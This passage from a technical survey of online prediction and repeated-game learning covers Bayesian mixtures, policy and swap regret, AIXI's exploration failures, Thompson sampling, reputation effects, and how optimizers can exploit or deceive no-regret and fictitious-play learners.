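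The gap grows without limit as n increases, though it may grow arbitrarily slowly. The mixture is still the better predictor in the long run, because its loss on any one sequence in the class stops growing while the rival loses one bit in every round. Ryabko leaves open whether the gap must ever be as large as log n.

The theorems prove that a good prior exists but don't provide a general way to find one, and a poor choice can greatly increase the loss. Ryabko illustrates this with hypotheses that each predict k 0s followed by endless 1s, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the data are all 0s, the mixture loses about 11 bits over 1,000 rounds when the k-th hypothesis has a weight proportional to 1/k², but 999 bits when the weight is 2^(−k).

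### Is the failure specifically Bayesian?

Ryabko argues that methods based on expert advice or on description length fail on the same example as Bayesian mixtures, so he doesn't see his negative theorem as a contrast between Bayesian and non-Bayesian methods. In his view, they all fail because the experts' probabilities for the data are already so small that any further penalty for choosing among them is too much.

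This is true of Hedge. In the original example, all the experts that have not yet suffered an infinite loss have made identical forecasts so far. Hedge bases its weights on past losses, so it leaves the prior proportions among these experts unchanged at any learning rate. Averaging the experts' forecasts with Hedge's weights therefore gives the same forecast as the Bayesian mixture. Methods that choose the expert with the shortest combined description of itself and the data do no better, because describing an expert that fits a typical sequence also takes about 0.92 bits per round on average.

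However, the argument does not extend to normalized maximum likelihood, which assigns each string of n outcomes the highest probability that any expert gives it, divided by the sum of these highest probabilities over all such strings. For strings without a 2, the highest probability is the coin's, and these probabilities sum to one. For each m from 1 to n − 1, the highest probabilities of the strings that change to 2s after m outcomes also sum to one. The total is n, so the method's loss exceeds the best expert's by log₂ n bits, or about ten bits over 1,000 rounds.

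Normalized maximum likelihood can be used only if n is known in advance. A construction in Ryabko's book avoids this by averaging over all possible lengths, which adds about 2 log₂ n bits to the loss. On the counterexample, this predictor is at most about 31 bits behind the best expert after 1,000 rounds, while the best mixture is about 917 bits behind on average. The predictor is not a weighted average of the experts, so this result doesn't contradict the theorem. It still uses only the experts' probabilities, so the class is more useful than Ryabko suggests.

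Ryabko also warns that raising the experts' probabilities instead of penalizing them would fail on other classes. The class of sequences that end in endless 0s is an example. Every string of n outcomes begins one of these sequences, so normalized maximum likelihood for n rounds gives all 2ⁿ strings equal probability and loses one bit per round. A mixture's loss on each of these sequences stays bounded.

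The coin that succeeds in the counterexample is a Bayesian mixture with a prior over the typical sequences instead of the experts. Each hypothesis in this mixture assigns probability 1 to a single sequence. The hypothesis for the sequence that occurs therefore has no loss, and the mixture's loss comes entirely from spreading its prior over many sequences. The theorem thus rules out mixtures whose priors are confined to the class of experts, but a Bayesian who is free to choose other hypotheses can do as well as the best expert.

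Ryabko therefore recommends that a forecaster who doubts that a class contains the true source enlarge the class until it does, allowing any part of the process that nobody understands to be arbitrary. Some mixture over the larger class then attains the lowest possible worst-case error, even if that error doesn't vanish. Enlarging the class helps only if something about the process remains predictable. The forecaster could instead keep the original class and try to minimize regret against it, but there is no general test for whether a mixture can succeed at this.

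## What if the opponent reacts to the predictor's own moves?

Regret compares a player with its rivals only on the outcomes that actually occurred. A player can therefore have no regret against an opponent who reacts and still earn far less than it could have.

The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other earns nothing. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in round 1 and then copies the other player's previous move.

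Over 100 rounds, a player who always defects earns 1 in the first round and 1/4 in each of the other 99, for a total of 25.75. A player who always cooperates earns 75. Yet the defector has no regret, because the opponent cooperated once and defected 99 times, and cooperating against those same moves would have earned only 0.75. The cooperator has a regret of 25, because defecting against the opponent's 100 cooperative moves would have earned 100.

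Hedge fails here for the same reason. Defecting earns 1/4 more than cooperating whatever the opponent does in a given round, so Hedge shifts weight towards defection at a steady rate. With its learning rate tuned for 100 rounds, it cooperates about 12 times on average and earns about 32. De Farias and Megiddo point out in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* that such algorithms cannot connect the opponent's cooperation with their own.

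### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a different measure. They write the loss in round t as fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ), a function of all the player's moves so far, so that the opponent's reactions are part of the loss. Ordinary regret compares the player's loss with that of a constant move y by adding up fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y), where X₁, X₂ and so on are the moves the player really made. This describes an impossible situation, in which the player makes one series of moves and the opponent reacts to another. Policy regret lets the opponent react to the rival:

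E[Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min_y Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y).

The two measures agree if the opponent doesn't react to the predictor's moves. But if the opponent plays tit-for-tat and the loss is one minus the payoff, they rank the players in opposite orders.

| Player | Payoff over 100 rounds | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 25.75 | 0 | 49.25 |
| Hedge (expected values) | 31.7 | 3.0 | 43.3 |
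| Always cooperates | 75 | 25 | 0 |

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether a player with no policy regret must also have no ordinary regret. The last row shows that against some opponents, a player can have no policy regret and still have ordinary regret.

A player can even keep its ordinary regret low by provoking rounds in which every alternative also does badly. Suppose the opponent answers a certain move with a round in which every move loses 1. A player who keeps repeating that move loses 1 in nearly every round, but its regret stops growing because every alternative is counted as losing 1 in those rounds too.

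### Opponents with short memories

Tit-for-tat reacts only to the last move, so a player can learn how it responds by repeating a move. Arora and colleagues turn this into a general method for opponents whose reactions depend on at most the last m moves. The method works with any algorithm that has sublinear ordinary regret. The player divides the game into batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and repeats one move throughout each batch. The player then gives the algorithm the batch's average loss as the loss for a single round.

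After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent remembers only the current move, so the player's loss is the same as if it had made that move all along. If the algorithm's regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret over T rounds is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the algorithm's own regret, multiplied by τ because each of its rounds lasts a whole batch. The second covers the rounds in which the opponent still remembers earlier batches, and the third covers an incomplete last batch.

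Arora and colleagues apply this to EXP3, a relative of Hedge for players who see only the loss of the move they made. With batches of length proportional to T^(1/3), its policy regret is of order T^(2/3). For two moves, a memory of one round and a million rounds, each batch lasts 47 rounds and the regret bound is about 43,000. Against tit-for-tat, this bound guarantees an average payoff of about 0.71 per round, close to the cooperator's 0.75.

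De Farias and Megiddo's Strategic Experts Algorithm also works when the experts are reactive strategies. The k-th time it selects a given expert, it follows that expert for k rounds, and it rates each expert only on the payoffs received while following it. In phase i it picks an expert at random with probability 1/i, and otherwise picks the one with the best record. The algorithm's average payoff eventually matches what the best expert would have achieved alone, provided the opponent is "flexible", meaning that an expert's long-run average payoff doesn't depend on what happened before it took over. Tit-for-tat is flexible because a single cooperative move is enough to make it cooperate again.

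How quickly the algorithm learns depends on how often it explores. Under the 1/i rule, it picks an expert at random only about 7.5 times on average in the first 1,000 phases. In *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, de Farias and Megiddo show that under this rule, their bound on the number of phases needed grows exponentially with the number of experts. If the chance of exploring falls like 1/√i, the expected number of random picks rises to about 62, and the bound grows only polynomially. Exploring at a constant rate lets the algorithm detect changes in the opponent's strategy, but it permanently sacrifices some payoff.

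### A prior over reactions

A Bayesian player can plan for the opponent's reaction before seeing it. Each hypothesis now describes how the opponent responds, so the mixture becomes

ξ(x | y) = Σᵢ wᵢ μᵢ(x | y),

where x stands for the opponent's moves and y for the player's. For every plan, the player can work out what each hypothesis predicts, including what the player would learn along the way and how it would use that knowledge.

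Suppose the opponent either always defects or plays suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in round 1 and then copies the player's previous move. A player who looks only one round ahead always defects. A Bayesian who plans for 100 rounds can test the opponent by cooperating in the first two rounds and continuing only if the opponent cooperates in response. Compared with constant defection, this test lowers the total payoff by 0.5 if the opponent always defects and raises it by 49.25 if the opponent plays suspicious tit-for-tat. The test is worthwhile if the probability of suspicious tit-for-tat is at least about 1%.

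In *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, Poland and Hutter (2005) tested this kind of planning in simulations of the same dilemma, with all payoffs multiplied by four. Their Bayesian player assumed that the opponent's next move depends, with unknown probabilities, on both players' latest moves. In effect, it used a separate copy of Laplace's rule for each of the four combinations of moves, and it planned up to eight rounds ahead. They compared it with an expert algorithm similar to de Farias and Megiddo's, whose 16 experts were fixed rules for reacting to the last round.

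The Bayesian player soon learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat and with an opponent who demands two cooperative moves in a row, but never with one who demands three. The player must foresee a possible gain before it tries three cooperative moves, and the mixture gives a low probability to the opponent cooperating in response. The later gains therefore outweigh the early losses only if the player plans much further ahead. In another game, the stag hunt, the player learned to cooperate with the opponent who demands two moves when it planned nine rounds ahead instead of eight.

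Poland and Hutter gave the expert algorithm 20,000 rounds, and it learned to cooperate with the most demanding opponent, but the Bayesian player often needed fewer than 100. The algorithm's proven guarantee is weaker still. Over T rounds, its gap to the best expert is only guaranteed to shrink like T^(−1/10), which is a factor of about 0.25 after a million rounds.

Settling on a strategy quickly helped in some games and hurt in others. In a version of the game of chicken, the expert algorithm usually yielded to the Bayesian player because the Bayesian player settled on a firm strategy first. But the Bayesian player gave in to an opponent that would yield only after three aggressive moves in a row, whereas the expert algorithm outlasted that opponent.

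These simulations are a limited test of Bayesian planning because the class was small and the player had help exploring. Until it had seen every payoff, it allowed that an unseen one might be 16, although no real payoff exceeded 4.

Poland and Hutter also take a general result in the Bayesian player's favour from Hutter's earlier work. If some strategy's average payoff approaches the best possible in every environment in the class, the Bayes-optimal player's does too. But large classes usually include some environments that don't permit such a strategy. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, no universal player can approach the best possible average payoff in general.

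### Irreversible choices

One reason is that a single choice can determine all later payoffs. Suppose the player and the environment each choose +1 or −1 in round 1, and the product of the two numbers is the player's payoff in every later round. If the player chooses +1 with probability one half or more, its expected payoff per round is zero or less in the environment that chooses −1. If the probability is lower, its expected payoff is negative in the environment that chooses +1. In either environment, a player whose first choice matched the environment's would earn 1 in every later round.

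Arora and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no player can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive opponent. Their opponent picks a move that the player makes in round 1 with some positive probability p. If the player makes that move in round 1, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does, and otherwise it loses nothing. The expected policy regret therefore grows like pT. The ordinary regret is zero, because in each later round every move has the same loss.

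Randomizing helped in the guessing game because the player could choose again at random every round and learn from the results. Here only one choice matters, and the player learns nothing until after making it. De Farias and Megiddo describe an opponent who rewards only a secret sequence of opening moves. If the sequence is 20 moves long, a player who guesses at random has less than one chance in a million of finding it, though one of the experts may happen to recommend that exact sequence.

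One response is to lower the standard by defining an expert's value as the average payoff it can secure from any point in the game, whatever happened before. An algorithm can learn this value, but the lower standard can hide large losses. For example, a grim opponent cooperates until the player first defects, then defects forever. Against this opponent, a player who always cooperates earns 0.75 per round, but the cooperating expert's value is zero because it would earn nothing if it took over after a defection. The defecting expert's value is 0.25, so an algorithm that averages 0.25 per round meets the standard.

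### Players who never explore

Bayesian players can also do badly when every mistake is reversible, because they may never learn that the opponent would cooperate. Suppose the player in the earlier example gives the suspicious tit-for-tat a probability of only 0.1%. By testing for it, the player would gain about 0.05 on average and lose almost 0.25 or more, so the player always defects. The opponent then defects in every round under both hypotheses, so the probability stays at 0.1%, even if the opponent would have cooperated from the second round onwards had the player cooperated from the start.

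The dominance bound doesn't help, because it covers only forecasts of what the player actually sees, and those are perfect here.

The same problem affects AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal player for a universal mixture over environments that react to its actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recounts a conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that it does not. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter attribute the failure to too little exploration. A player that values early payoffs more than late ones has to act on its prior before it has learned much, and it never gathers the evidence that would correct that prior.

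They also show that a bad universal prior can make a player stick to almost any behaviour. Take a mixture that gives weight 1/11 to an ordinary universal mixture and 10/11 to a "threat" predictor. The threat predictor makes the same forecasts as the ordinary mixture as long as the player always defects, but if the player ever cooperates, it predicts a payoff of zero forever. The player therefore expects at most 1/11, or about 0.09, per round from cooperating, even if the ordinary mixture predicts the highest possible payoffs. Against tit-for-tat, defection yields 0.25 per round, so the player keeps defecting. Both parts of the mixture predict this equally well, so their weights never change.

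This is still a universal prior, because every computable environment has positive weight. By dominance, its total log loss exceeds the ordinary mixture's by at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. Yet this change of prior can reduce a player's payoff by two thirds in every round.

The threat works only on players that value future payoffs. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences if it considers only the next payoff, since no later punishment can deter it. But such a short-sighted player always defects in the prisoner's dilemma.

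Leike and Hutter describe a second prior that makes every action look equally good to a player with a finite lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third, under which AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time, takes no action at all. They also prove that any computable strategy, even doing nothing, is nearly optimal under some universal prior, and conclude that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of prior.

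Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these priors are unnatural, which is a reason to doubt that anyone would choose one, but there is no accepted test of naturalness. One could require that a short program translate between the prior's programming language and a standard one, but someone would still have to choose the standard language. The requirement also wouldn't exclude the threat above, because "always defect" takes very few bits to describe. Exploration can also fail without any elaborate threat, as it does for the player with the 0.1% prior.

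### Thompson sampling

A Bayesian player can explore more by using Thompson sampling. It draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current weights, and acts as if that environment were the true one. It does this for long enough to cover most of the future that counts toward its objective, then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) extends this method to general environments.

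In the example with the 0.1% prior, one draw in 1,000 on average selects suspicious tit-for-tat. The player then cooperates, and the opponent's next move shows which hypothesis is true. If the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, the player cooperates from then on.

Leike and colleagues prove that this works for any countable class that contains the true environment. The expected gap between the player's future payoff and the best possible one tends to zero, even under priors that would stop a Bayes-optimal player from exploring. They don't show how fast the gap shrinks, and the player may never stop making mistakes. For example, if the class includes environments in which a better path opens at some later time, the player has to keep checking for it forever, though less and less often.

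Exploration can lose a lot of reward when most of the alternatives are bad. In an example based on theirs, a player has 101 options. The first gives a reward of 0.99. One of the other 100, chosen uniformly at random, gives 1, and the rest give 0. Over 100 rounds, the Bayes-optimal player always takes the first option and falls 1 short of the maximum total reward. Thompson sampling tries the others until it finds the best one, and falls about 50 short on average.

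The theorem also doesn't limit what the player loses while it learns. To show that regret is sublinear, Leike and colleagues have to assume that the environment is recoverable, meaning that after any sequence of mistakes, a player who switches to the best strategy regains nearly all the value it would otherwise have had, with the remaining loss shrinking over time. The grim opponent doesn't satisfy this assumption, but tit-for-tat does if the player looks further and further ahead as the game goes on, because repairing cooperation takes only one round.

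Suppose the player gives 99% to the grim opponent and 1% to one who always cooperates. Both opponents cooperate as long as the player does, so the weights don't change. A Bayes-optimal player with a long horizon would defect only if the unconditional cooperator were more than about two-thirds likely, so it keeps cooperating. Thompson sampling selects the unconditional cooperator in 1% of draws and then defects. It has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 draws and is certain to do so eventually. If the opponent is grim, the player's payoff then falls from 0.75 to 0.25 per round for the rest of the game. Defecting is now the best reply, so the player still counts as asymptotically optimal.

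## Can an opponent profit from knowing how the predictor learns?

A player who learns from an opponent's past moves gives that opponent some control over what the player will do next. An opponent who knows the learning rule can accept a worse payoff now to change the player's forecasts, and profit from the change later. How much the opponent can gain depends on the game and the learning rule.

### Fictitious play

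In fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951, a player forecasts the opponent's next move and plays a best response to that forecast. The forecast is a weighted average of the frequencies of the opponent's past moves and an initial guess. After t rounds, the frequencies have weight t/(t + k) and the guess has weight k/(t + k), so a larger k makes the guess matter for longer.

The survey *Belief Learning* explains that fictitious play is Bayesian. Its hypotheses are that the opponent draws every move independently with the same unknown probabilities. If there are two moves and the prior over their probabilities is uniform, the initial guess is one half and k is 2, which gives Laplace's rule. For more than two moves, the prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which works like a set of imaginary past observations. If the prior counts move j αⱼ times and the opponent has made it nⱼ times in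 t rounds, its forecast probability is

(nⱼ + αⱼ)/(t + Σᵢ αᵢ).

None of these hypotheses allows for an opponent with a plan. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2015) gives an example of what such an opponent can do. Each cell below lists the payoff of the opponent, here called the teacher, and then the learner's.

| | Learner plays left | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher plays top | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
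| Teacher plays bottom | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

The teacher earns more from top than from bottom whatever the learner does. The learner's best reply to top is right, so both earn 13 in the game's only equilibrium. But left is the better reply once the probability of bottom exceeds one half. If the teacher plays bottom in round 1, a learner using fictitious play with a uniform prior raises its forecast for bottom to 2/3 and plays left in round 2. If the teacher keeps playing bottom, the learner keeps playing left, and from round 2 on the teacher earns 15 per round and the learner 7.

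The learner could avoid this if it knew the teacher's payoffs, because it would see that the teacher gives up payoff by playing bottom. Schipper compares the game with one in which bottom earns the teacher 17 and 14 instead of 15 and 9, which makes it the teacher's best move. A learner that reaches equilibrium in this second game has to respond to bottom with left. A learning rule that ignores the teacher's payoffs can't distinguish the two games, so the learner must also respond with left in the first. Schipper concludes that no such rule can both lead to equilibrium in every game and be one that each player wants to keep using when the other uses it.

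The teacher can earn at most 15 per round by committing to a single move, but it can do slightly better by mixing its moves. If it plays bottom just over half the time, left is still the learner's best reply, and the teacher earns almost 15.5 per round. This is the game's Stackelberg value, the most the teacher can earn by committing to a strategy when the learner best responds to it.

### Building a reputation

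Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved that a player can lead Bayesian opponents in this way even if they know the player's payoffs and suspect a trick. A long-lived player faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and has seen all the earlier moves. The opponents give some prior weight to a committed type, who always makes the single move the long-lived player would most like to commit to. In every Nash equilibrium, the long-lived player's payoff then has a lower bound that approaches the payoff from that commitment as the player becomes more patient.

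Wolitzky's *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* gives a short proof, which we can follow in Schipper's game. Suppose the opponents put 1% weight on a type that always plays bottom and the other 99% on any types at all, including one that maximizes its payoff. Now let the long-lived player play bottom in every round.

By Bayes' rule, each play of bottom divides the committed type's weight by the probability that the opponent gave to bottom. If that probability was one half or less, the weight at least doubles. Starting from 1%, it can double six times, to 64%, but a seventh doubling would take it above 100%. The opponent therefore expects bottom with a probability of one half or less in at most six rounds, and plays left in all the others. In general, if the prior weight is w and the opponent best responds to the move whenever it expects it with a probability above q, the opponent fails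 to best respond in at most log w/log q rounds.

This is the earlier limit of log₂(1/w) wrong guesses, which follows from the dominance bound and is about 6.6 for a weight of 1%. The bound holds even if the committed type doesn't exist, so a player can benefit by imitating that type. The inequality that guarantees good forecasts also ensures that opponents will soon expect the imitator to act like the committed type and will respond in a way that benefits the imitator.

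In the worst case, the long-lived player earns 9 in each of the first six rounds and at least 15 in every later round. If it values each round at 99% of the one before, its weighted average payoff is at least 14.65. At 90%, the guarantee falls to about 12.2, which is less than the 13 from the ordinary equilibrium. Because the player could imitate the committed type, it earns at least this guarantee in every equilibrium, even one where it does something else.

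The result holds only if the long-lived player expects, with high probability, to play very many rounds, a condition that *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) stresses. Levine and Fudenberg add that the result needs changing when the players don't move at the same time, because different strategies may then look the same to the opponents. For example, a shop can't build a reputation for quality if nobody buys from it.

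Wolitzky reports that Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showed in 2004 that a false reputation eventually disappears if the opponents see the player's moves only through noise. After what looks like a long run of bottom, the opponents would blame a single top on the noise, so the player can occasionally play top for the extra payoff. These lapses continue forever, and they eventually reveal that the player isn't committed.

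Long-lived opponents are harder to lead. They may fear that the player will punish them if they switch to left, and as long as they don't switch, seeing the player choose bottom won't disprove this, however often it happens. Their forecasts of what actually happens become accurate, but they never learn what would have happened if they had switched, like the Bayesian players who never explore.

### Exploiting learners with no regret

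Hedge has sublinear regret against any opponent, even one whose moves are not independent draws. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* whether this guarantee protects a player who uses Hedge from an "optimizer" who knows the algorithm and plans ahead.

They first show that the optimizer can secure almost its Stackelberg value per round against any learner with sublinear regret, as long as none of the learner's actions is redundant. The optimizer plays its Stackelberg strategy with a small change that makes the desired reply strictly better for the learner than the others. In Schipper's game, the optimizer would play bottom 51% of the time. Any other reply then adds a constant amount to the learner's regret each time, so the learner can use it in only a vanishing fraction of rounds.

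The optimizer can earn at most a sublinear amount more if the players' payoffs always add up to the same number or if the learner has only two actions. When the learner has three actions, the optimizer can sometimes earn more than that, depending on the game and the algorithm. The table shows a game from the proof, with the optimizer's payoff first and 0.1 in place of a small number that depends on the algorithm.

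| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer's Stackelberg value here is zero. The optimizer profits when the learner plays right only if it plays bottom more than half the time, but then the learner's best reply is middle, and the optimizer loses 2.

Suppose, however, that the optimizer plays top for 500 rounds and bottom for the next 500, and that the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff against the moves so far. Ignoring ties, this is the result:

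| Rounds | Optimizer | Learner | Optimizer's total | Learner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | +50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | +900 | 0 |

Middle would be the best reply in the second half, but it does so badly in the first half that its total payoff catches up only in the last round. The learner plays Right instead, and the optimizer earns 0.9 per round.

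The same trick works against any mean-based algorithm, which is one that rarely plays an action whose total past payoff is far below another's. The usual versions of Hedge and EXP3 are mean-based in long games. In 2018, Braverman and colleagues had found a similar weakness in auctions, where a seller who knows that a buyer bids by EXP3 can extract almost all the value the buyer would get from the goods.

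### Swap regret

The learner in the last table has no regret, because it earned nothing in total and the best fixed action, middle or right, would also have earned nothing. But in the 450 rounds when it played right, it would have earned 450 by playing middle.

Swap regret counts such missed gains. For each action, it takes the rounds in which the learner chose that action and asks how much another one would have earned in the same rounds. Formally, it is

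max over π of Σₜ [r(π(bₜ), t) − r(bₜ, t)],

where bₜ is the learner's action in round t, r(b, t) is the payoff that action b would have earned in that round, and π is any rule that replaces each action with an action. Ordinary regret allows only the rules that replace every action with the same one.

Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner's swap regret is sublinear, the optimizer can't beat its Stackelberg value by more than a sublinear amount. Low swap regret means that each action the learner plays is close to a best reply to the mix of moves the optimizer made in the rounds when the learner chose that action. The optimizer therefore earned about as much in those rounds as it would have by committing to that mix, and by definition no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value. Summing over the learner's actions gives the bound for the whole game.

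The proof also shows why a learner with two actions is safe. Ordinary regret covers every replacement rule except the one that exchanges the two actions. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from always playing one and always playing the other, so low regret implies low swap regret.

Blum and Mansour showed in 2005 how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. Their method runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each action, which learns what to play instead of that action. A learner can also get low swap regret by best responding to calibrated forecasts. If the forecasts are right on average over the rounds where the learner chooses a given action, that action is close to a best response over those rounds.

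*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that low swap regret is also necessary to keep an optimizer from earning much more than its Stackelberg value. If a learning algorithm can suffer a swap regret of R, there is a game in which some optimizer earns a total of R/2 more than that value. The game in the proof gives the optimizer 2^N moves against a learner with N actions, so it may not resemble any game the learner will face.

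A learner's protection against the optimizer can also develop slowly. In an example from *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), the optimizer gains r/ε per round when the learner's average swap regret is r, where ε is a fixed number in the payoffs and r is no larger than ε. If ε is 0.01 and the learner still has an average swap regret of 0.001, the optimizer gains 0.1 per round, a hundred times the regret.

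A Bayesian learner could instead use a wider prior. If some of its hypotheses allow the optimizer to switch from top to bottom, it will notice the switch within a few rounds and play middle. But this defeats only that plan. A Bayesian who always plays a best response is deterministic apart from ties, so some sequence of opponent moves will still make it do badly. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) points out that in matching pennies, an optimizer who can simulate such a learner wins every round, twice the win rate implied by its Stackelberg value.

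### Several learners at once

In 2024, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider introduced a geometric way to compare learning algorithms. They describe each algorithm by its "menu", the set of long-run frequencies of move pairs that an opponent can produce against it. The menu of the learner in the 1,000-round example includes top–left in 50% of rounds, bottom–left in 5% and bottom–right in 45%. The menu of an algorithm with low swap regret excludes these frequencies, because the learner plays right only against bottom, and right is a poor reply to bottom.

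*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) uses menus to study several learners who face one optimizer, such as sellers on an online marketplace who face its owner. It calls a group of learners non-manipulable if the optimizer, whatever its payoffs, can do no better in the long run than repeat one fixed mixed strategy. A single no-regret learner is non-manipulable exactly when it has no swap regret. This equivalence doesn't extend to groups, and an optimizer may be able to manipulate learners who each have low swap regret.

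Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that prevent such manipulation without shared random numbers, but every learner has to follow the scheme and compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also prove that a group of learners can't be efficient, non-manipulable and free of regret in every game unless an efficient randomized algorithm can find Nash equilibria, which most researchers doubt.

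The optimizer is also no longer guaranteed its Stackelberg value when it faces two no-regret learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which it earns less, because the learners' moves can be correlated over time in a way that hurts the optimizer.

### How hard is it to find the best plan?

In *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) work out how an opponent can best exploit a learner that uses a continuous-time version of Hedge in a zero-sum game. The opponent's best plan is to repeat one fixed mixed strategy. If the learner has m actions and a learning rate of η, the opponent's total gain over the value of the game is at most (ln m)/η.

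Against ordinary Hedge, which updates only once per round, the optimizer can sometimes gain an extra amount proportional to ηT by alternating between two strategies. The sequence that made two experts wrong in turn is an example. With payoffs between −1 and 1, this extra gain is at most ηT/2. Hedge's regret bound is the sum of this term and (ln n)/η, where n is the number of actions, so a well-chosen learning rate keeps both small. With the best rate for two actions and 1,000 rounds, the optimizer's total extra gain can't exceed about 37.

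When the players' interests are only partly opposed, the best plan can be very hard to compute. Assos and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best total payoff against fictitious play in every such game. Learners are still not safe, because the plan that earned 900 in the earlier example is simple, and the proof concerns games with many actions and only about half as many rounds as actions.

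### Deceiving a learner who counts

In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) study learners whose behaviour depends only on how often the optimizer has made each move. Fictitious play is their main example. They define honest play as announcing a mixed strategy and sticking to it, so randomizing isn't deceptive in itself. The "deception bonus" is how much more the optimizer can earn with the best sequence of moves than with the best honest strategy.

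One of their games is matching pennies with a third option for the learner, which pays the optimizer nothing and the learner a tiny positive amount. The optimizer's best honest strategy is to mix its two moves equally, and the learner then takes the third option. If the optimizer alternates between its moves, a fictitious player predicts the wrong move after every odd round and loses the next round. After every even round the counts are equal, so it takes the third option. Over 100 rounds, the optimizer earns 51 instead of zero.

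Counting learners are easy to plan against when the optimizer has few moves to choose from. The order of past moves doesn't affect the learner, so the optimizer only has to find the highest total payoff for each combination of counts, working forward from the start of the game. With two moves and 1,000 rounds, there are about 500,000 combinations, compared with 2^1000 possible sequences.

If the learner remembers only the last m moves, an optimizer with non-negative payoffs can secure at least half the best possible total by dividing the game into blocks of m rounds. It alternates between using one block to fill the learner's memory and using the next to profit. Ahmadi and colleagues adapt this to an optimizer who knows only that the learner uses one of several rules. The optimizer tries the plan designed for each rule and gradually favours the plans with the highest payoffs. This version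 requires a "blank" move that gives both players a payoff of zero and can clear the learner's memory.

When the optimizer has many moves to choose from, planning becomes hard even in zero-sum games. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible total payoff against fictitious play. In one example, the optimizer has only five moves but must spend 12,900 rounds preparing before it can collect its first payoff.

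Ahmadi and colleagues estimated the typical size of the bonus by drawing payoffs at random between −1 and 1, computing the best plan against fictitious play, and averaging over 500 games for each setting. The bonus was consistently low in games with independent payoffs and much larger in zero-sum games, where it grew with the number of actions. In both kinds of game, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

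The result for zero-sum games is due more to fictitious play, which is deterministic and can have linear regret, than to learning in general. In any zero-sum game against a learner with sublinear regret, Deng and colleagues' theorem rules out a bonus that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Learners with a budget

A learner can no longer guarantee low swap regret when each player has a limited budget for the whole game, as in many advertising auctions. Suppose a bidder can afford to win 500 of 1,000 auctions. Each win is worth 1/2 in the first 500 auctions and will be worth either 1 or nothing in the last 500. If the bidder spends half its budget early, it falls 125 short of the best possible total in both cases, and any other division leaves a larger shortfall in one of them. Fikioris and colleagues cite earlier proofs that no learner with a budget can guarantee sublinear regret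 on every sequence.

They show that such a learner can still avoid manipulation. Their benchmark is the most an optimizer can earn by committing to a strategy if the learner best responds within its budget. An optimizer who also has a budget may commit to two phases, because it can earn more by spending heavily for a while and sparingly afterwards. Against their algorithm, no optimizer earns more than this benchmark plus an amount of order √T, even though the learner doesn't know the optimizer's payoffs.

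The algorithm best responds to randomized forecasts that are calibrated separately for each of the learner's responses. A second calibration condition weights cost errors more heavily when the budget is tight. Without it, the learner could keep overestimating the cost of a good action and never try it. The second condition also ensures low regret against an optimizer who repeats one mixed strategy or changes it only a few times.

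### When does being led do harm?

Low swap regret limits what the optimizer gains, but it doesn't prevent the learner from losing. In Schipper's game, an optimizer who plays bottom just over half the time holds a learner with no swap regret to about 9.5 per round, compared with 13 in the equilibrium. A stubborn player who always plays right does better, because an optimizer who understands this will play top, and both earn 13. This works only because the stubborn player would keep playing right even if the optimizer kept playing bottom, whereas a no-regret algorithm would have to switch to left.

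In other games, both players gain when one of them teaches. Suppose two hunters each choose stag or hare. A hunter who chooses hare earns 3 points whatever the other does, while one who chooses stag gets 4 if both choose it and 0 otherwise. Stag is worth choosing only if the other hunter is at least 75% likely to choose it. Two hunters who learn by fictitious play with uniform priors each start out thinking the other is 50% likely to choose stag, so both choose hare forever.

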